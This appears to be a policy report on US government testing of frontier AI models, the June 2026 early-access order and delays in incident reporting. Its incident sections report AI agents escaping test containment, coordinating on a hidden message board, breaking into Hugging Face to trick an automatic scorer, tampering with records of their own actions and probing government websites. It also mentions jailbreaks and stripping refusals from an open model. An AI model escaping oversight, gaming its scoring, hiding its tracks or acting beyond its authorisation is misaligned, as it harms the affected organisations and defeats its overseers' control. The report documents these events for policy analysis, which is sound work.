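A raw score needs something to compare it with. Testers can use a human baseline, such as how long an expert takes over the same task, or a threshold fixed in advance, above which a model counts as dangerous. The NSA needs a threshold of this kind for its classified tests. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models. To combine tests of different difficulty, it borrowed item response theory, a method for working out both how able students are and how hard their exam questions are. If a model has ability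 θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance.

The last step is to publish a report. CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July, 31 days after GLM-5.2 came out. By then, anyone who wanted the model could have obtained a copy. The agreements with American developers are valuable mainly because they let CAISI do the same testing before a model is released.

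### What CAISI found about Chinese models

CAISI had already evaluated several models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in 2025, and NIST lists an evaluation of its newer DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. The GLM-5.2 assessment puts V4 Pro beside three American models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
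|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

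The two programming tests show why a government might want its own benchmarks. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test, but by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers may have trained their models on material that includes the public problems, which would inflate scores on the public test. But the two tests also measure different skills, so the scores don't show how much of the difference between the two results comes from such training.

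The choice of test also affects which model looks most dangerous. Mythos Preview is 16 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but has no lead on the security puzzles.

The most important finding for response time is that an open model roughly matched an American model's cyber abilities within about four months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals. If a four-month lag is typical, restricting access to an American model gives defenders a few months.

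GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and it refused most of them, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

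### DualChem

In autumn 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made up of ambiguous requests. Scale and the centre began a partnership in February 2025, and DualChem is the first benchmark from it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the answers could help with either harmless or harmful work. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

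Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got about 50 per cent of the 600 questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. With this many questions, luck would usually shift a score by no more than 4 percentage points either way, so the best models really are better than the typical one.

Sehwag said that her team wanted to study "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user could already do. A direct measurement would compare two groups of people:

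uplift = novices' success rate with the model − novices' success rate without it

DualChem gives only indirect evidence of uplift, because it scores the models' answers without testing whether novices can use them to make anything. A correct answer adds little if it is also in a textbook. If a procedure needed five correct answers, a model with an independent 67 per cent chance of getting each one right would get all five right about one time in seven. A user who could spot mistakes and ask again would do better, but a novice often can't spot them.

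Scale also found that models answered most of the questions even when they had identified them as potentially dual-use. That alone is defensible, because students and working chemists often ask such questions. But Scale also expected the models to refuse when they assessed the risk as high and the benefit as low, and to answer when they assessed the opposite. It found no such pattern, which is more worrying. The models' assessments of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts' assessments. A safeguard that relies on the model's own judgement therefore looks weak against a careful attacker, who would phrase every request as ordinary chemistry.

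These are Scale's own figures, and Scale hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields. It keeps the questions secret so that models can't learn them in training. The secrecy makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

### What a score can establish

A government test can show that a model is dangerous far more easily than it can show that a model is safe. If a model builds a working attack on V8 without cheating, it has that ability. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget might have led to a success.

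Tests also become less useful as models improve. All five models in the table scored at least 95 per cent on each of three mathematics tests that CAISI ran, so those tests can't be used to rank them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that many dual-use biology tasks no longer provide useful information either. The recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks, including some that may bear on real-world risks. Testers therefore have to keep writing harder tasks, which takes money and experts.

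Agents are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made in the process. There is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act. Most of the scores above also measure only what a model can do when asked. In the breakouts of summer 2026, agents did things nobody had asked for, and officials can't judge from a high hacking score how likely an agent is to do that.

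### The British institute and Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

Small gains in reliability at each step can make a model much more likely to complete a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and success on one does not affect the next. A model must then succeed at each step 96.3 per cent of the time to complete 30 per cent of attempts (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30), and 98.4 per cent of the time to complete 60 per cent. The number of completed attacks therefore doubles when the failure rate per step falls from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent.

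Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get a lead this large by luck about 18 per cent of the time. The April result is more solid, because even one success shows that the model can complete the simulated attack. It is less certain that the model could do the same against a real company, whose staff might notice the intruder and lock it out.

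CAISI also tested Mythos Preview. Its July assessment includes the model's scores but is mainly about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. An American water utility that wanted to know whether an AI system could complete a whole attack would have learned more from the British centre, and three months sooner. The two centres work together, so American officials may know more than the public does. Even so, the arrangement is odd, because the companies that build these models are based in the United States.

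### Money, directors and missing reports

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill before the House would authorise more. A reliable public count of the centre's staff is hard to find, but the Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and reports that people have left.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One hired in April 2026 was out within days. His replacement, evidently Chris Fall, whom NIST named as director in its May press release, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Tests can continue under an acting director, but access to models depends on companies' goodwill, and companies presumably find it easier to put off someone who has another full-time job.

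In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In late November its web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. The centre did release *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* this autumn under its new name, but it has stopped publishing assessments of particular models, during the same months in which companies were disclosing that their agents had broken out of test environments. The centre may well be testing in private and showing the results to companies and other agencies, but a hospital or a state legislature can't act on results it never sees.

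The accord has made the centre's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if companies build their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. The usual answer is that companies can limit what private evaluators see or stop working with them. Companies could do the same to CAISI, because its agreements are voluntary.

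### Closer to the White House

About six months before the October plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the White House, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to CNA, citing the news site The Information. The two were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had begun informally by November.

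Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider push to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and to give less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The administration also has a motive to alter or bury findings because it is racing China and would not welcome a public finding that one of the best American models is dangerous.

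Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It could also speed up decisions, because testers who report directly to the officials who settle disputes between agencies might save days between assessing a model and deciding what to do about it. More money is less certain, because Congress would have to approve any White House request.

The centre's independence was already limited, because it answered to a political appointee and had renegotiated its agreements with companies to fit the administration's policy. The October plan cannot explain the missing reports, since Congress was asking about them in August. Lutnick's invitation came before the halt, but no public evidence connects the two.

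Publishing the centre's findings would protect them better than its position in the government would. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so buyers can learn about an unsafe car regardless of what the president thinks of its maker. If CAISI published its assessments on a fixed schedule, with the dangerous details removed, critics would have much less reason to worry about whom its staff report to. At present, if the centre found a serious danger in an American model and the White House chose to ignore it, the public might never find out.

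## Early government access to new models under the June 2026 order

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the government a second way to get access to unreleased models, in addition to CAISI's agreements with developers. Security agencies can request access to the models that are best at hacking, up to 30 days before any other outsider gets it. Companies can decline, as they can with CAISI.

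### From Mythos Preview to a signed order

Trump's advisers had spent years attacking the people who wanted the government to review AI models before release. David Sacks blamed a "doomer industrial complex" for spreading fear to win regulation, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and Michael Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". By May 2026 the administration was quietly reviving pre-release review, which Biden's officials had begun on a voluntary basis.

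Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April prompted the change. Officials could picture the danger of the model's hacking skill, which threatened banks and power companies as well as government networks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the work on an order together with Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their jobs may help explain why the order focuses on cyberattacks and gives the Treasury a leading role.

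Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft included a request for up to 90 days of access, later cut to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong forum commentary, welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

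Trump was due to sign on 21 May but cancelled the signing that day, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version in private on 2 June, though some accounts wrongly give the date as 21 May. It isn't clear which changes persuaded him to sign, but a shorter access period would fit his complaint.

### What Section 3 provides

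Section 3 of the order (number 14409) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a test and a procedure. Commerce, where CAISI did its testing, was only one of the departments they had to consult.

The NSA director uses a classified benchmark to choose which models count as covered frontier models. The agencies set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that reaches it is covered. Secrecy has some benefit, because a company that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just under it, and foreign hackers who saw the benchmark would learn which skills worry the NSA most. But it also means that a company has to ask whether its next model will be covered, because it can't work that out for itself.

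The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides alone whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. Each review would take somewhat longer, but the agencies would still make the final decision.

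The procedure is the voluntary framework. In the text that the White House published, it lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government

The 30 days in the middle item end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. News reports often shorten this to "30 days before public release", which isn't quite accurate. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government two days would still comply with the order.

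The partners get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, could use the model to find security flaws in its own software and fix them before criminals have the same tool. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

The order's clause against compulsory licensing comes at the end of Section 3 and limits only that section. It does not change the government's powers under other laws, which became important ten days later.

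### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 15 April and to the public on 1 May. In early March it asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is. The agencies get access on 16 March, 30 days before the partners and 46 days before the public.

If the model has the dangerous skill from the water utility case, and assessing, deciding and acting again take 12, 10 and 14 days, the government finishes after 36 days, on 21 April. The partners already have the model by then, but the public doesn't get it for another 10 days. In the original case, criminals might already have been using the model while officials worked, so early access is a real advantage when everyone cooperates.

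The procedure can fail in at least four places, though. One is that the company might never ask. The order has no penalty for staying away, and a small developer might not suspect that its model is above a classified threshold. A Chinese company like Z.ai has no reason to take part.

The model might also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to hacking. If it were mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, it would fall below the cyber threshold and not be covered. CAISI might discover the problem under its own agreement with the company, but Section 3 doesn't provide for early access on biological grounds.

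Timing is a third weakness. By 1 March the company's own staff may have been using versions of the model for weeks, perhaps to write code or run experiments. A developer may approach the government about a model under development, but the access period counts back from a release, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August Meta became the third major developer to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A review timed to a release can come too late for such accidents.

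Finally, the review may find a serious danger without preventing the model's release. Suppose on 28 March the testers prove the model can take over the water controllers, and the company decides to release it on schedule anyway. Section 3 doesn't require the company to fix the problem or give any official the power to postpone the release. The government would have to find that power in another law.

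### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

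The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No release has come to light since. There is no public list of participants, and attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to anything.

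The order classifies the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision baffling. The framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and who may become a trusted partner. Publishing most of that seems unlikely to help an attacker, and a rural hospital that wants early access can't prepare to qualify without knowing the conditions.

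Secrecy also favours the largest companies, which have read the rules and can plan releases around them. Companies left out of the briefing could struggle to decide whether to opt in, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says that most open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, were left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked for the framework to be published. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public won't learn the reasoning behind any evaluation.

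The order may also have deprived the public of information it used to get from CAISI. In June officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That would explain most of the silence that members of Congress asked about in August. The pause evidently had exceptions, since the assessment of GLM-5.2 came out in July.

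### Which models the government saw early

Officials did not wait for the framework before getting involved in releases. These are the publicly known cases from the summer of 2026:

| Model | Developer | What happened | Framework finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | Commerce imposed export controls on 12 June; the models returned after work on their security | No |
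| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Limited preview from 26 June at the government's request; wide release on 9 July | No |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | Google said on 21 July that the government had had access before release | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Sam Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed it before release | Yes |

The first case was the most disruptive. The Brennan Center (2026) described the government's action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice, the controls took both models off the market for everyone.

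Before GPT-5.6 was released, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the rollout, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and started with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The restriction delayed the wide release by 13 days.

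Astra is the model most likely to have gone through the finished framework. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" on its own scale for cyber danger. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, but said "we of course did it." It isn't public whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered frontier model, how many days officials had it, or what they found, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made Astra safer.

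### A request or a duty?

The best argument for the voluntary design is that the agencies finished a framework in 60 days without a new law. Congress still hasn't passed a basic framework for advanced AI, which Altman expected it to do when he first testified there in 2023. A company that has agreed to a review is also less likely to fight it in court.

Cooperation can bring in information that lawmakers would not have thought to require. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a statement about the recent discoveries in cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that companies disclosed the discoveries and then assessed the danger together with the agencies. A statute written in June might easily have required companies to report hacking scores but not new mathematics. The disclosures may have had nothing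 to do with the framework, but they show what companies will sometimes share with officials they talk to regularly.

Supporters of light regulation also worry about China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a geopolitical analysis, argued that the limits on American releases threatened to slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. A legal duty to wait would apply to every covered release, so it could do more harm. Still, GPT-5.6 was delayed by only 13 days, while GLM-5.2 trailed a comparable American model in cyber abilities by about four months.

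Supporters of mandatory reviews worry that a company could refuse a voluntary one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the order but said he would go further and make reviews mandatory. He had already introduced a bill with Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department run them. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also wants Congress to turn the order's protections into requirements.

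So far the largest companies have mostly cooperated, but this is weak evidence that a voluntary system works. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The White House denies this. It said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), which also found that companies felt they had to keep the government happy.

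Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that nothing stops an administration from abusing the same informal power. It could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or block one company's model while allowing a competitor's. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This proposal seems right to me but incomplete.

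A company under informal pressure has no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal. It can still refuse if it is willing to take the risk.

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make early government access mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

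Under the bill, the company in the hypothetical case could no longer decline to take part, a model that helped with pathogens would get a review, and the NSA could delay the 1 May release until the company had dealt with the water controllers. The bill would do less about a model already running inside the company, unless the final rules treated internal use as deployment.

The bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses its deadline. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it means that whether a model gets reviewed depends on staffing. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it, so 30 days is probably enough for one model. If four companies submitted models in the same month, the NSA would need enough testers to review all four at once, or some could be released unreviewed.

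## How the government learns that an AI system has gone wrong

The model that led the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and datasets, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so early access under the June order would not have covered it. When a model goes wrong inside a company, officials depend on somebody telling them, which often took weeks or months in 2026.

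### Who can tell the government, and who must

The developer usually knows the most about an incident, because it holds the logs of what its agents did. No federal law specifically requires a developer to tell the government that its model has broken into someone else's computers. Biden's reporting rule came closest, but it covered training runs and test results, and Trump ended it. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These rules did not cover OpenAI in July, when it was preparing for a possible stock market listing but had not yet listed.

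Some victims do have a duty to report. Banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident. A 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major attack to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, but only once CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA postponed the rule from October 2025 to May 2026, and the rule doesn't appear to have been in force in July. Hugging Face had no obvious federal duty to report the attack but reported it anyway.

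Federal agencies face the tightest deadline. Federal guidelines give a civilian agency one hour to tell CISA about a compromise of its systems, but the hour starts only when its security staff identify the compromise.

Outside researchers and journalists have no duty to report anything, and they mostly see the traces that AI agents leave on public websites. Intelligence agencies can see more, but they mainly watch foreign targets and the law restricts their spying on Americans, so they are probably better placed to learn of an accident at a Chinese laboratory than at one in San Francisco.

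### The attack on Hugging Face, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. The models, running as agents, were supposed to work alone and offline. They found ways to reach the internet, improvised a message board to leave each other messages, and then broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

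Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first known message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI saw signs of it |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal system | OpenAI's security staff, but its leaders did not know about the message board |
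| 8 July | Agents got back online and rebuilt the message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement | The public, but nobody had named the attacker |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and, at about this time, Hugging Face |
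| 21 July | OpenAI took responsibility in public | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs | Everyone |

Forlini adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were the attackers.

The table relies heavily on OpenAI's account of its own failures. METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, so the entries for May depend largely on what OpenAI reported. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the agents' attempts to escape to around 9 July, a day later than OpenAI does. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

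In the response chain, T starts at the first detectable sign of danger, even if nobody notices it. By OpenAI's dates, that sign came on 12 May, 60 days before the attack began. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on day 69. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before then. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

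There may also have been a warning outside the company. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts found his evidence consistent with the agents' known behaviour. There is no evidence that the probing led to a breach in May, but an investigation at the time might have led OpenAI to the message board two months before the main attack.

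Hugging Face was much quicker. Its AI tools flagged the intrusion, and it then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI was assessing at about the same time.

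Even so, Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it or who was running the model. Police or intelligence officers who read its disclosure on 16 July could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign state. The evidence that the attack came from a test gone wrong was in OpenAI's logs. A victim's report can therefore alert the government quickly but still leave it unable to stop the source of the attack.

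### What federal agencies knew and did

The FBI seems to have heard first. According to Reuters' sources, Hugging Face had already called the bureau by the time OpenAI told the company who was responsible, around 20 July. The exact date of the call isn't public. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the bureau declined to comment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, soon said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

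The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed it publicly, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). No public account gives a date on which OpenAI notified CISA, the NSA or the federal testing centre. OpenAI's statement, published on 21 July and updated through the end of the month, mentions the company's safety committee, Hugging Face, outside security advisers and the maker of the software its agents had exploited, but no American agency (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may have called officials privately.

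Congress seems to have learned of the incident from the news. On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. These two members have perhaps the clearest responsibility for overseeing CISA, but they apparently knew little more than the public did. Their letter cites OpenAI's public post and press articles as its evidence (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

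That information was also incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. In August METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions.

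The agents kept attacking other people's systems after they had the answers, which points to a problem in how they were trained. If they had stopped once they had the answers, officials might have thought that better security on the test environment was enough. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security matter and later blamed models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A first report to the government may therefore be good enough to start containing an incident but a poor guide to its cause.

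### How long other incidents took to come out

The Hugging Face attack became public faster than most of the other incidents known from 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the government or public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | From 11 July | 16 July from the victim; 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
| Breaches of outside organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
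| Unauthorised activity by Google's agents | May | Google confirmed it in September | 3 to 5 months |
| Probing of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | From 13 May | OpenAI disclosed part of it on 26 August; a researcher found more in September | 105 days for the first part |
| Entry into Australia's Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent | 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
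| Unexpected activity by OpenAI agents on US government websites | Summer | OpenAI told agencies in the weeks before 25 September, when the incidents became public | Unknown |

The first row probably has the shortest delay because the victim was a technology company that was watching its own systems closely. Where no victim raised the alarm, the delays that can be calculated are about three months or more. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, so the typical delay may be longer than the table shows.

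In the Australian case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had entered the portal without permission and got around its access limits, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records. If the agent had reached them, thousands of people might have gone 84 days without knowing that somebody else had their medical history.

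The incidents on American government sites were less serious. One agent used login details it found online to get Census Bureau data that was already public. Others posted public SEC data on an internet forum. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found that an agent had also tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed the Census and SEC incidents, denied that any of the three was a breach, and was still looking into the Education Department case.

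The affected agencies found no harm to private data or their systems, but none is known to have noticed the agents' activity before OpenAI or outside researchers did. In *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, Elliott and Huo (2026) point out that OpenAI was also unaware of it at the time. An agent with a more harmful aim might also have gone unnoticed at first.

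Outside researchers can make up for some of this, but only after an incident has happened. Transluce also found suspicious activity involving the Justice Department and the websites of five states, but could not link all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. According to Hindustan Times, Sam Altman conceded that some disclosures had come later than the company wanted and said it was dealing with the most severe incidents first. That order is sensible if the company can tell early which incidents are severe.

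The most important missing dates are when the developers found out. Only the Hugging Face attack has a clear one, 20 July. Without that date for the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 84 days passed before the company found out and how many passed between then and its report. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while a reporting deadline could fix slow reporting.

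Other gaps in the public record make the federal response hard to judge. The record doesn't show when the agents visited the three American agencies' sites or when each agency heard from OpenAI. It also doesn't include the exact days of the first Anthropic breach and Google's incident, or any date on which those two companies told federal officials.

No single federal office would receive all such reports. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, and it generally withholds their names to protect them. Each third party learns about its own incident. An official who had seen the May probing, the June entry into the Medicare portal and the July attack together might have recognised a pattern, but nobody had to report all three to the same office. The information centre that the 2025 AI Action Plan proposed could collect these reports if companies had to submit them.

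### The investigations

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in early September, about seven weeks after the company had taken responsibility. Congressional investigators can seek subpoenas, so they may be able to obtain the missing dates even if OpenAI is unwilling to provide them.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that attack can't have prompted it. The FTC has not published any findings that would show whether the inquiry now covers the summer's breakouts.

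Neither investigation will speed up the next report. They could even discourage companies from reporting, since a senator began investigating OpenAI soon after it published a detailed account of its failures. A company that keeps a similar incident quiet faces no specific federal penalty for doing so. It risks embarrassment and perhaps worse legal trouble if the incident comes out, but the events of 2026 suggest that this can take months.

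Congress could change these incentives by making reports mandatory. In mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate".

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

Congress has not set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents, but California and New York have, and both count from when the company learns of the incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

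New York's deadline looks five times as strict. To see how much difference it would make, split the delay in two:

total delay = time to discover + time to report

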